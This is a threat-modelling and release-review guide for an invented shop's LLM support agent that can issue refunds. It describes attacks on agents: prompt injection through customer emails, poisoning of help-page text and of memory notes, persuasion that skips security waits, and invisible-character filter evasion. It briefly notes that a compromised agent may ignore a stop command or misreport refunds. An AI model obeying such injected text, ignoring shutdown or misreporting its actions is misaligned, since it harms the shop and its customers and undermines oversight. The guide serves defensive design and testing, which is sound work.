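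OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration) keeps the existing frameworks and links their entries to common requirements, each with its own identifier. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* names Rob van der Veer as OpenCRE's founding father. The taxonomy that came with MOSAIC also uses the OpenCRE platform.

Linking each framework to a common set of requirements takes much less maintenance than linking the frameworks directly to one another. For 25 frameworks, it takes 25 crosswalks instead of 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300. When OWASP renumbers its list, somebody has to correct one set of links instead of 24. A company that labels its tests with the common identifiers would have to relabel them only if the requirement itself changed.

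Chaining is still a problem because two entries mapped to the same requirement are linked only through that requirement. If SAIF's limited powers and NIST's least privilege both map to the same identifier, an architect can find the two texts in a minute, but she still has to read them to learn that SAIF's entry applies only to agents.

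## Design and threat modelling on one system

A crosswalk helps a team find related entries, but the team still has to decide which framework to use first and what to produce from it. The procedure below applies all three kinds of framework to one system. Each step produces input for the next, and the table from step 6 goes to the people who review the system before release.

| Step | Input | Output |
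| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Describe the system | Its purpose, configuration and contracts | A diagram of components, data flows and trust boundaries |
| 2. Set requirements | The diagram and a design framework | Requirements, each with an owner |
| 3. Look for threats at each boundary | The diagram, the requirements and STRIDE, a set of six threat categories | A list of threats |
| 4. Build attack paths | The list of threats and ATLAS | Two or three sequences of techniques, with places to interrupt them |
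| 5. Look for omissions | The threats found so far and the OWASP lists | Extra threats, and entries set aside with a reason |
| 6. Rank and treat | The complete list, a scoring method and a control catalogue | A table of threats, controls and what remains |

Threats found in steps 3 to 5 often lead to new requirements, so the team returns to step 2 several times.

### Step 1: the support agent and its boundaries

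An invented online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent retrieves help pages, looks up orders, keeps notes between conversations and can refund up to £50 without approval. The shop rents the model from an outside provider and calls it over the internet. Unlike the mail assistant, this agent can pay out money and serves anyone who emails it.

Shostack + Friends Blog recommends identifying the kind of AI use before listing threats. It classifies uses by combining the three ways of running a model with four purposes: attack, defence, business value and software development. The shop calls somebody else's model for business value, so it can skip most advice on protecting training data.

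In Nagaraja and Bahsi's case study in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, the organisation instead runs a ready-made model on its own computers, so that patient records don't go to an outside company. Disclosing an order is usually less harmful than disclosing a medical record, but the shop should still leave out of the prompt anything the model doesn't need, such as card details.

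The shop's diagram has five trust boundaries:

| Boundary | What crosses it |
| --- | --- |
| Customer to agent | Emails, some with forged sender addresses |
| Help pages to agent | Articles by staff, and questions that customers post beneath them |
| Notes to agent | Text that the agent saved in earlier conversations |
| Agent to provider | The whole prompt, including order details, and the model's output on the way back |
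| Agent to tools | Requests to look up an order, save a note, send a reply or make a refund |

Outsiders write the questions under the help pages, which the agent also retrieves. These questions are easy to overlook because staff think of the pages as the shop's own text. Much of the content in the notes comes from customers' emails, although the notes look internal too.

The position of the last boundary also matters, because Nagaraja and Bahsi treat components inside a trust boundary as trusted and generally leave them out of the analysis. If the shop's team drew a single boundary around the agent and the refund service, it would not examine the request that moves the money. With a boundary between the two, the team has to ask who can influence that request.

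### Step 2: requirements and the refund cap

The team starts from SAIF's three principles for agents: human control, limited powers and observability.

| Principle | Requirement | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited powers | The refund service pays at most £50 per order, only to the card used for the purchase, and at most £1,000 a day in total | Payments engineer |
| Limited powers | The shop's software, not the model, decides whose orders a conversation can look up | Orders engineer |
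| Human control | Refunds above any of these limits wait for a member of staff, and staff can switch off the agent's refunds at the refund service | Support manager |
| Observability | A log that the agent cannot edit links every refund to the email, pages and notes in the prompt | Operations engineer |

The off switch belongs at the refund service because a compromised agent may not obey a command to stop. OWASP, in the document on its scoring system for agents, warns about shutdown controls that rely on software commands an agent can ignore.

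OWASP's verification standard can help the team word its requirements, but it doesn't include a method for assessing risk, so the team has to decide for itself that refunds need the strictest rules.

The refund limits also have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "never refund more than £1,000 a day" would fail even without an attacker, because the model handles each email with no record of the agent's other refunds.

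Suppose somebody finds an email that reliably gets an undeserved refund and posts it online. In one day, 500 people use it successfully, at £50 each:

- Without a daily cap, the shop loses 500 × £50 = £25,000.
- With a daily cap of £1,000, the refund service stops paying after 20 refunds, and the shop loses at most £1,000.

The cap limits the shop's loss however many malicious emails succeed. If 5,000 succeeded, the shop would lose at most £1,000 with the cap, compared with £250,000 without it. A filter on incoming mail doesn't limit the total loss. Even if it stops nine malicious emails in ten, ten times as many get through when attackers send ten times as many.

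Thieves who stay just below the £1,000 daily cap could still take nearly £30,000 in a month, so the shop also needs an alarm for unusual refunds. Twenty false refunds are enough to reach the cap, after which genuine customers have to wait for a member of staff. If genuine refunds average £600 a day, the cap leaves enough room on a normal day but probably not after the shop sends out a faulty batch.

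The refund service has to reserve each amount against the daily cap before paying it. If it only checks the day's total and then pays, several simultaneous requests could pass the same check and together exceed the cap.

### Step 3: STRIDE at each boundary

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. The name is made from their initials.

| Category | Meaning | Example on the support agent |
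| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or system | Someone forges a customer's address and asks about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | A question under a help page contains a false returns policy, which the agent repeats |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record proves otherwise | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the shop can't show which email led to it |
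| Information disclosure | Giving data to someone with no right to it | A reply includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | False refunds use up the daily cap |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without the necessary permission | A customer gets the agent to make a refund that only staff should approve |

Nagaraja and Bahsi use STRIDE-per-element, a variant in which the type of each component in the diagram determines which threat categories the team considers. Running software, which they call a process, can suffer all six kinds of threat. For a data store, the team considers every category except spoofing and elevation of privilege. For a data flow, it considers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and for an outside party, only spoofing and repudiation.

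The healthcare system has five outside parties, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores. Under the standard rules, these give 10 + 99 + 42 + 16 = 167 combinations. Most of them concern data flows, so a small team can save a lot of time by focusing on the flows that cross a trust boundary.

The rules also make it important to draw the model as the right type of component. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing theirs as a data store, which would have excluded spoofing and elevation of privilege. They drew it as a process instead because it plays an active part in the system and they control how it runs.

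It is better for the shop's team to draw the agent's software and the model together as one process, and the model's provider as an outside party. If the team drew the model itself as an outside party because the shop doesn't control it, the analysis would exclude elevation of privilege, the category that covers undeserved refunds.

An attacker can get an undeserved refund through persuasion alone, without hidden text or technical tricks. In one of OWASP's scenarios, developers have told an agent to put customer satisfaction first in urgent cases. An attacker pleads for an immediate account reset, and the agent skips a 24-hour security wait and hands over the account. A filter that looks for planted commands might miss the plea because it reads like a message from a worried customer.

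This step adds two requirements. The agent may search only the articles that staff wrote, not the questions beneath them, and it may send replies only to the address on the customer's account. Someone who forges a customer's address can still start a conversation, but the replies go to the real customer.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE to AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes model inversion (recovering training data by querying a model), and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training. These definitions are useful for a company that trains models, but they don't fit the shop well. Its worst disclosure would probably involve customers' orders, which were never in the training data. A customer can also talk the agent into a refund without making the model break a safety rule. The shop should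 keep the original meanings and use the AI versions to look for additional threats.

They also mark "probabilistic" trust boundaries on the diagram, because AI systems behave less predictably than ordinary software. This idea is more useful here, since the same email may produce a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. The shop's team could mark the boundary between the agent and its tools, and a tester would then know to send each test email several times.

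### MAESTRO as an alternative to STRIDE

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers rather than sorting threats into six categories. The team looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that pass between layers. The layers below follow OWASP's description, each with an example of what the shop might find there.

| Layer | Possible problem for the support agent |
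| --- | --- |
| Foundation models | The provider introduces a new model version that grants refunds more readily |
| Data operations | Outsiders' text gets into the help pages or notes |
| Agent frameworks | The software that assembles prompts mixes up two conversations |
| Deployment infrastructure | Someone steals the agent's login for the refund service |
| Evaluation and observability | Nobody reads the logs, or the tests predate the current model |
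| Security and compliance (across the other layers) | Former support staff can still read the notes |
| Agent ecosystem | Customers' own agents send the shop thousands of refund requests |

The layers help the team notice two problems it could easily miss with STRIDE: a new model version and outdated tests. Neither requires an attacker, so a team that asks only how someone could spoof, tamper or steal may never discuss them.

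MAESTRO is less precise than STRIDE about individual data flows. A team could discuss the agent framework at length without noticing that the refund request needs its own check. MAESTRO is most useful for systems with several agents, where an attack may spread through the shared framework or from one agent to the next. For one agent on a rented model, the provider handles much of the first layer, and there is fairly little to analyse in the last. The shop can use STRIDE for the main analysis and then spend a few minutes on MAESTRO's seven layers.

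### Step 4: attack paths from ATLAS

STRIDE produces separate threats. The team now uses ATLAS techniques to connect them into paths.

| Path | Techniques, in order | Where to interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | LLM prompt injection; AI agent tool invocation; external harms | At the refund service |
| Notes | LLM prompt injection; AI agent context poisoning (memory); AI agent tool invocation; exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | When the agent saves or loads a note |
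| Help page | RAG poisoning; LLM prompt injection; external harms | When the software adds pages to the search index |

RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is the technical name for retrieval, and RAG poisoning means planting harmful content where the application will retrieve it. For example, a false payment link planted in a help page could reach customers who ask an unrelated question about a delivery.

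Using STRIDE, the team found that an attacker could tamper with a note. When the team traces where a planted note goes next, it finds a flaw it had missed. The agent keeps all notes in one pool and loads whichever ones resemble the current email, so one customer's note could influence the agent's conversation with another. The rule about reply addresses would stop the agent from emailing the second customer's details to the attacker, but the planted note could still distort the agent's answers and refund decisions.

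Inspecting each note for malicious text could miss an attack spread across many harmless-looking notes. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker spends weeks feeding harmless-looking preferences into a marketing agent's memory, until the agent publishes a post with malicious links. The shop therefore adds a requirement that each note belong to one customer, contain only a few fixed fields (such as preferred language and open complaints) and expire after 90 days.

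All three of the shop's attack paths would pass through prompt injection on a graph like the one MITRE made of the OpenClaw attacks. No filter stops prompt injection reliably, so spending the whole budget on it would be a mistake. The best places to interrupt these paths are the refund service, the note store and the search index, where ordinary software can enforce a rule every time.

The team may disagree about whether a customer email containing injected instructions is direct or indirect prompt injection. The customer is the agent's user, which suggests direct, but the instructions arrive in content the agent reads. The team can avoid the argument by using the identifier for prompt injection as a whole in the threat table.

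The team should also record which release of ATLAS it used. The release number is a safer reference than the month, because MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file is numbered 2026.07 but has a modification date of 27 May.

### Step 5: what the OWASP lists add

The team now compares its findings with the 20 entries on the LLM and agentic lists. Most entries match something it has already found, but three lead it to new threats.

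Misinformation is easy to miss with ATLAS and STRIDE, because it needs no attacker. The agent might tell a customer that the shop's two-year guarantee lasts five years. The shop can reduce this risk by having the software insert fixed wording whenever a reply concerns refunds or guarantees.

Unbounded consumption is related to denial of service, but the agent can remain available while it happens. For example, if someone sends the agent very long emails and it answers all of them, the provider's bill keeps rising.

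The team's own design is vulnerable to human-agent trust exploitation. A member of staff must approve any refund above a limit, and sees a summary that the agent wrote. If a malicious email has influenced the agent, it has probably influenced the summary too. The approval screen therefore has to show the original email and the order record next to the summary.

The team excludes insecure communication between agents because the shop has only one agent. It records this reason because adding a second agent would bring the entry back into scope. Nagaraja and Bahsi's study shows why such reasons matter. They added excessive agency and insecure output handling from an older OWASP list because they found no direct equivalent in ATLAS. They left out overreliance on the model because they assumed its outputs were trustworthy. If the shop's team made the same assumption, it would miss the threat of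 the false guarantee.

The threat table now has these main entries:

| Threat | Identifiers | Control | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email obtains an undeserved refund | LLM01:2026, LLM03:2026, ASI02, AML.T0051, AML.T0053 | Limits in the refund service | Losses of up to £1,000 a day, and delays for genuine customers |
| A planted note affects other customers | ASI06, AML.T0080.000 | Fixed fields, one customer per note, expiry after 90 days | False facts in the attacker's own record |
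| A question under a help page steers replies | LLM09:2026, AML.T0070 | Search only articles by staff | An attacker who has a staff login |
| A reply discloses another customer's order | LLM02:2026, ASI03, AML.T0086 | Software decides whose orders to look up; replies go only to the address on the account | An attacker who controls the customer's mailbox |
| The agent promises something the shop doesn't offer | LLM07:2026; no ATLAS technique | Fixed wording on refunds and guarantees | Errors on other subjects |
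| Long emails run up the provider's bill | LLM06:2026, AML.T0034 | Limits on email length and daily spending | No automatic replies after the budget runs out |

The table lists at most two ATLAS techniques per threat, in line with jinnu92's advice against collecting references for their own sake. The same guide warns against splitting ownership when one threat appears on several lists, so a working version of the table needs a column naming one owner per row. It also needs a test for each control, and the results go to the release review.

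### Step 6: scoring the refund threat

The team needs to rank the threats to decide what to fix first. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores each threat from 0 to 10. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts with a score from version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. It then adds an uplift for features of the agent that make the flaw more dangerous:

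uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The refund threat has a CVSS score of 5.3. This assumes that an attacker can attack over the internet without much difficulty, needs only an ordinary customer account, and can alter a limited amount of data. OWASP uses the same combination of ratings in one of its examples. The score would be higher if people could get refunds without an account.

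Each of the ten factors gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The team scores the agent as it was before the controls:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It makes refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can make changes, but only through a few narrow tools |
| Natural language | 1.0 | The wording of an email can lead directly to a refund |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a narrow range of information about orders and customers |
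| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same email can produce different decisions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs show only part of what led to an action |
| Persistence | 1.0 | Its notes last between conversations |
| Dynamic identity | 0.0 | It has one fixed login |
| Multiple agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It cannot change its instructions or tools |

The factors add up to 5.5. OWASP's default threat multiplier is 0.97, for an attack that somebody has demonstrated. The uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.55 × 0.97 = 2.51. Added to 5.3, this gives 7.81. With no controls, the mitigation factor is 1.00, so the score is 7.8, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

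The mitigation factor is 0.83 for partial or unproven controls and 0.67 for strong ones that work reliably in realistic conditions. The new controls therefore reduce the score to 6.5 before testing and to 5.2 if they pass. Both scores are in the Medium band.

OWASP says that teams should not average scores or set priorities based on differences within a band. It also says the 0.67 is provisional until organisations report how well their controls work. These cautions are sensible, and the formula has other limitations.

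A daily cap of £1,000 and one of £20,000 would get the same mitigation factor if both worked reliably, so the shop can't use the score to choose the amount. Strong controls also limit any score to 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no threat with strong controls can be rated High or Critical, even if the remaining harm would bankrupt the company.

The factors have equal weight for every threat. If staff had to approve every refund, autonomy would fall from 1.0 to 0.0, but the score before mitigation would fall only from 7.8 to 7.4. The team could also count the approvals as a mitigation, but that would credit the same control twice.

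The severity bands may do little to separate threats. In OWASP's ten worked examples, four threats start with CVSS scores in the Medium or Low bands, but after the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. One rises from 2.1 to 7.1. For that case, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because repairing the technical flaw alone would barely change the risk. This advice may be the most useful result of the calculation, since it directs the team to the agent's design.

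AIVSS also adds its own list of ten agent risks, ordered by severity as experts judged it. The list differs from the agentic Top 10, although OWASP (2025) spoke of a shared language across its lists and the scoring system when it announced the Top 10. Goal manipulation is last on the AIVSS list, while the closely related goal hijack is first on the agentic Top 10. An appendix maps one list to the other.

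A small shop may prefer a simpler score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Likelihood is 5 when anybody can carry out the attack with readily available tools. If the refund threat has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, it scores 20, which they class as critical. The cap might reduce the impact to 2 and the score to 10, which is medium. The numbers are still judgements, but the team can see that the cap limits the damage without making attacks less likely.

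### Starting from the system or from a list

The procedure starts from the system, though some people start elsewhere. The Shostack + Friends Blog supports starting from the system because a threat's importance depends on who runs the model and what it is for. It recommends extending established methods such as STRIDE by asking how AI changes what can go wrong.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's method, architectural risk analysis, also starts from the system, examining its components and how they work together. According to the blog, the institute's analysis of language models focuses heavily on training, so the shop can use the method, but many of the results will be irrelevant to it.

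In Jinnu92's guide, a fictional security engineer starts with 30 entries from OWASP's lists, asks whether each applies to the company's system, and scores the ones that do for likelihood and impact. He then looks up ATLAS techniques for the risks that score medium or higher and assigns responsibilities using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

This order helps a team that is new to AI. STRIDE includes elevation of privilege as a category, but it doesn't describe how a model may follow an instruction in an email. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection might consider only stolen passwords.

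On the support agent, the two orders would probably find different things:

| Threat | Starting from the system | Starting from the lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeserved refunds | Found if the team knows about prompt injection | Found |
| Questions under help pages | Found by asking who can write to each source | Easily missed, because the lists describe planted documents but not this source |
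| Notes shared between customers | Found by following the attack path | Found if memory poisoning scores high enough for a closer look |
| False refunds that use up the cap | Found under denial of service | Easily missed, because the cap is part of the shop's own design |
| A false guarantee | Easily missed, because there is no attacker | Found under misinformation |
| Staff who trust the agent's summary | Easily missed, because the staff do have permission to approve | Found under human-agent trust exploitation |

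The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Jinnu92's engineer also needs some description of the system to explain how each attack would work with his company's own tools and data sources. The difference is that he scores the entries before anyone has followed the data. He might score memory poisoning low because the notes look harmless, and the team would then never build the path that reveals the shared pool.

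A team can also start from what it has to protect. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) describes the OWASP list as a collection of top risks rather than a comprehensive threat model, and maps attacks to assets instead. In this example, many of those assets, such as training data and model parameters, are the provider's concern, and the shop would have to add its refund budget and its customers' trust. Asking what the shop could lose is still a good way to begin step 1, because it draws attention to the refund service before anyone discusses models.

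The analysis should start with the system, then move to the lists, because mistakes made in that order are easier to correct. If a team misses the false guarantee, it will find it when it compares its results with the 20 entries in step 5. But if the team doesn't know about the questions under the help pages, it could reread the lists many times and still not discover those questions.

A team new to AI should still spend an hour reading the lists before it draws the diagram. It should not score or discard anything at that point, because it doesn't yet know where outsiders' text enters the system or what the agent can do with it.

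## The review before release and internal AI risk reviews

Before the support agent answers real customers, it should go through a release review, in which someone outside the team checks that the controls in the threat table work and decides whether the shop can accept the remaining risk. Larger organisations may also run internal AI risk reviews, which take every proposed use of AI through the same process from the first request onwards. These cover legal, privacy and reputational risks as well as security, and the release review is one of their last stages.

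### From a threat to a decision

No test can show that a threat such as "An email obtains an undeserved refund" will never happen. The team therefore restates each threat as a claim about the system that a test could prove false. The test provides evidence for a decision. The results below are invented.

| Threat | Claim | Test | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undeserved refunds | The refund service pays at most £1,000 a day | On a test copy, submit 30 refunds of £50 at the same moment | Payment ledger: 20 paid, 10 held | Release, if the risk owner accepts the loss |
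| A planted note | The agent never loads one customer's note for another | Save a note with a code word in one account, then send 100 similar emails from a second account | The code word is in none of the 100 logged prompts | Release |
| Disclosure of an order | The order system answers only for the customer in the conversation | Use the agent's login to request a second customer's order | The order system's log of refusals | Release |
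| A false guarantee | Every reply about guarantees contains the fixed wording | Ask 200 questions about guarantees, phrased as customers phrase them | 194 replies with the wording, six without | Release on condition that staff check these replies until a fix is in place |
| Long emails | Spending on the model stops at the daily budget | Set the budget to £5 on a test copy and send 200 long emails | The provider's bill: £9 | Send back |

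The last control failed because the software added up its costs only every few minutes. This failure holds up the release, even though the other four rows are satisfactory.

The evidence should come from where the harm would happen. An agent can write "I have refunded you" without making a refund, or make one without mentioning it, so the tester counts payments in the ledger. Automated tests often rely on a second program to judge whether an attack worked, and that program can be wrong. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) treats this judging as a classification problem, in which missing a successful attack and raising a false alarm are separate errors. Checking the ledger avoids both errors for refunds, but somebody has to read at least a sample of the replies to check for guarantees.

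### What 300 tests can show

The first row of the table concerns the cap. The team also wants to know how often malicious emails work on the agent, so a tester sends it 300 different ones. None obtains a refund, which makes the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) 0 out of 300.

The true rate could still be above zero. If each malicious email succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tests is (1 − p)^300. For p = 0.1 percent this is 74 percent, so a clean result would be no surprise. For p = 1 percent it is only about 5 percent. One percent is therefore the 95 percent upper bound: if the true rate were any higher, a run of 300 tests would have produced at least one success more than 95 times in 100. A simple approximation gives nearly the same answer:

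upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a success = 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

At 500 malicious emails a day, a 1 percent success rate means an average of five refunds, or £250, a day. About one day in fifteen would have nine or more. To lower the bound to one refund a day, the tester would need 1,500 tests without a success. A single success in the first 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

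IBM suggests that organisations include thresholds for successful prompt injection among the risk indicators for each use of AI. Such a threshold means little without knowing how many tests were run. A team that reports no successful injections after 20 tests has shown only that the success rate is probably below 14 percent.

The tests also have to differ from each other. If a tester sends 30 different emails ten times each, she has 300 results, but if each wording either always works or never works, they count as only 30 tests and the bound is nearly 10 percent. Repeats are still useful because the agent's decisions vary, so the record should give both the number of different emails and the total number of sends.

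Srivastava and colleagues, who work in the responsible AI office of the IT company Infosys, add that an attack success rate applies only to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible in an audit, so they suggest averaging several runs. They also warn that the attack attempts have to suit the application. The support agent could get an excellent score on general prompts asking for dangerous information, even though none of them mention refunds.

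### Attackers who adapt

The bound assumes that the test emails and real malicious emails are random samples from the same population. An attacker violates this assumption by trying different wordings until one works, then sending it again.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 always gets a refund. With 300 emails, the tester would miss it about three times in four. An attacker who tries 500 wordings a day has a 39 percent chance of finding it on the first day and a 97 percent chance within a week. Once he finds it, he and anyone he shares it with can get a refund every time. The tester correctly calculated a bound of 1 percent for random emails, but that bound doesn't apply to an email chosen because it works.

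Srivastava and colleagues review a study in which disguised text, such as invisible characters, got past widely used filters in up to 100 percent of attempts. In another study they review, tests that a program generated as it went along exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than a fixed set. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because developers adjust the agent until it passes. The shop can improve on a fixed set by giving a tester two days, a list of the controls and freedom to change tactics after each failure. If all her attempts fail, the reviewers know how much effort the agent withstood, but not how it would fare against someone who spends a month on it.

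The daily cap therefore carries the decision, because it limits the loss whatever the success rate, and the reviewers can test it directly.

The 300 tests still help the shop judge whether genuine customers will face delays. If genuine refunds average £600 a day and malicious ones take another £250, the total stays £150 below the cap. If the tests had shown a success rate of 5 percent, malicious emails alone could have used up the cap on most days, delaying genuine refunds even though the shop's losses were limited.

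The reviewers also have to ask how long an attack could go on. The shop has an alarm for unusual refunds, but in this example nobody checks it between Friday evening and Monday morning. An attacker who starts on Friday night could use up the caps for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and Monday's before the office opens. The risk owner therefore has to consider a possible loss of £4,000.

### The review record

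The record has to make sense to someone who was not in the room, perhaps a year later and after a theft. For the support agent it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | The agent, its four tools and the refund service, as configured on the test date. The provider's training of the model is out of scope |
| Versions | The model's version number; OWASP's LLM list of 2026 and agentic list of December 2025; ATLAS 2026.07; AIVSS 0.8 |
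| Evidence | Where the test emails, logs and ledger are stored, and who ran the tests |
| Open findings | Six of 200 replies about guarantees lacked the fixed wording. The operations engineer has 30 days to fix this |
| Residual risk | Undeserved refunds of up to £1,000 a day, or £4,000 over an unattended weekend |
| Accepted by | The finance director, for six months |
| Reopened by | A new model, tool, data source or permission |

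The scope matters most when something goes wrong outside it. If the shop later connects the agent to its telephone line, the record will show that nobody tested spoken requests.

The support manager should not be the one to accept the refund risk. She gains from an early release because the agent saves her staff time, but the losses fall on someone else's budget. The finance director is a better choice, with a reason to ask whether £1,000 is the right cap. The risk of disclosing customers' orders is harder to assign, because the customers would suffer the harm and nobody at the shop can accept it for them. The shop can at least have the person who answers to customers and the regulator for personal data sign that entry.

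The six-month limit makes the finance director look at the risk again even if nothing seems to have changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, which accompany its AI Controls Matrix, set a maximum interval of one year. They call for assessors who are independent of the teams that build and run the system, and for adversarial testing where it applies.

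### Changes that reopen the review

Each of the four triggers can undo a decision that was sound at the time:

- A new tool can get round an old limit. If the marketing department lets the agent issue discount vouchers, the vouchers don't pass through the refund service, and the daily cap doesn't apply to them.
- A new data source can let outsiders in. Product reviews, for example, would bring back the problem that the team solved when it excluded the questions under the help pages.
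- A new permission can change the numbers. If the shop raises the limit per order from £50 to £200, five false refunds use up the daily cap instead of 20.
- A new model makes the 300 test results obsolete, because they describe the old one.

The last trigger is the hardest to notice. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks and mitigations for financial firms, warns that a provider may retrain a model, edit its hidden instructions or alter its default settings without telling customers. Some providers let customers pin a version, which means they stay on that version until they choose to move. A separate entry warns that even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input, so one odd reply doesn't prove that the provider changed anything.

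A small daily test can distinguish the two. Suppose the shop sends 30 new malicious emails to a test copy every night. If a silent change raises their success rate to 10 percent, the first night's batch has a 96 percent chance of revealing it. A single batch would miss a rise to 2 percent more than half the time, but a week of batches would almost certainly reveal it.

Reviewers can also miss changes on the shop's own side. FINOS wrote *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reports that deployed systems often diverge from the designs that reviewers approved, and more so when agents write the code. Some FINOS members describe their architecture in a machine-readable language called CALM, so that software can compare the running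 system with the approved version. The shop could use a simpler nightly script to check that the refund limits are still £50 and £1,000 and that the agent still has exactly four tools.

Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes similar advice for financial firms in Singapore. The advice is to prepare monitoring and contingency plans before deploying a system, and to record later changes so that the right people review them.

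### Matching the depth of review to the stakes

A full threat model, 300 tests and the finance director's signature would be excessive for a tool that suggests product descriptions. Risk tiering sorts proposed uses of AI into levels, each with its own depth of review. The shop could do this with three questions:

| | Description writer | Complaint summariser | Support agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
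| Do outsiders write text that the model reads? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it handle customers' data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it act without a person's approval? | No | No | Yes |
| Review | One page, which the owner signs | Threat list, and tests of who can see what | Threat model, independent tester, and finance director's acceptance |

All three could run on the same rented model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) starts from this point and argues that risk depends mainly on how a model is used, and that even a flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to invent facts, has to be judged in the context of a particular use. An invented detail is embarrassing in a product description, but in the support agent's reply it could be a promise that the shop has to honour.

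The shop should set the agent's risk tier before it takes any controls into account. Otherwise the team could argue that the cap makes the agent low-risk and so skip the review that would test the cap.

Legal tiers serve a different purpose from the shop's own. Google Cloud Community's *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* lists the four in the EU AI Act as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Chatbots generally count as limited risk, and the main requirement for them is transparency to users. The support agent could therefore be near the bottom of the legal scale and at the top of the shop's.

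### CORTEX: a score in five layers

Some researchers want to replace such questions with a calculation. The most detailed proposal, *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities from 0 to 1.

The first layer starts with likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale up to 5. Likelihood depends on how often a problem occurs in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Impact depends on the kind of harm, so that a leak of personal data gets 5 and a hallucination gets 3. The formula then bends their product into a curve:

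U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Here k sets the steepness, and the published figures use k = 3 with L × I divided by its maximum of 25. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U = 1 − e^(−3 × 0.8) = 0.909.

The next three layers add five modifiers, each between 0 and 1. They are context (how sensitive the setting is), governance (how much oversight the system falls under), technical exposure, environmental exposure (how public the system is) and residual risk. The score is a weighted sum:

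score = 0.35 × U + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical + 0.10 × environmental + 0.15 × residual

For a public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set the modifiers at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Prompt injection then scores 0.318 + 0.438 = 0.756. The tiers are critical from 0.85, high from 0.70, moderate from 0.50, low from 0.30 and minimal below that, so prompt injection rates as high. The fifth layer repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the score changes.

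The modifiers add 0.438 to every score for this chatbot, and U can add at most 0.35, so none of its vulnerabilities can be rated minimal or critical. The 29 published scores run only from 0.438 to 0.770, and six of them, including those for prompt injection, leaks of personal data and deepfakes, tie at 0.756.

Controls affect the score only through the residual risk modifier. If the shop's controls were perfect and the modifier fell from 0.60 to zero, prompt injection would still score 0.666. A reviewer couldn't use the score to decide whether to add a daily cap, because the cap would hardly change it.

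The governance modifier sometimes raises the risk score when it should lower it. The published bands give higher values to organisations with mature, audited processes, so a company gets a higher risk score for being well run. The bands also give higher values to heavily regulated uses, which makes sense because a failure there has legal consequences.

The curve also flattens towards the top, although its designers want the most serious combinations to escalate disproportionately. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

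CORTEX has not been validated against outcomes. Muhammad and colleagues tested it only with their own simulation, in which the median score for prompt injection was 0.755 and 90% of runs scored below 0.771. This shows that small changes to the inputs produce small changes in the score, which is almost certain to be true of a weighted sum. The simulation doesn't show that vulnerabilities with high scores cause more harm than those with low scores, or that two reviewers would choose the same modifiers.

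The paper acknowledges that incidents are underreported, that its impact scores rely heavily on expert judgement and that a single number is a crude way to represent controls. It does not mention two other problems. It describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents into the 29 groups, but the counts in its table add up to 624. It also gives T1546 as the ATLAS reference for prompt injection, which is not in the ATLAS identifier format, so copying it into a review record would introduce an error.

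The list of modifiers could still be useful as questions for an intake form. The reliance on past incidents is a bigger problem for the shop. Excessive trust in what an interface displays has only two incidents in the table, so its likelihood is zero and it scores 0.438, in the low tier. But the shop's team had to redesign its approval screen because of a closely related threat.

### The FINOS framework

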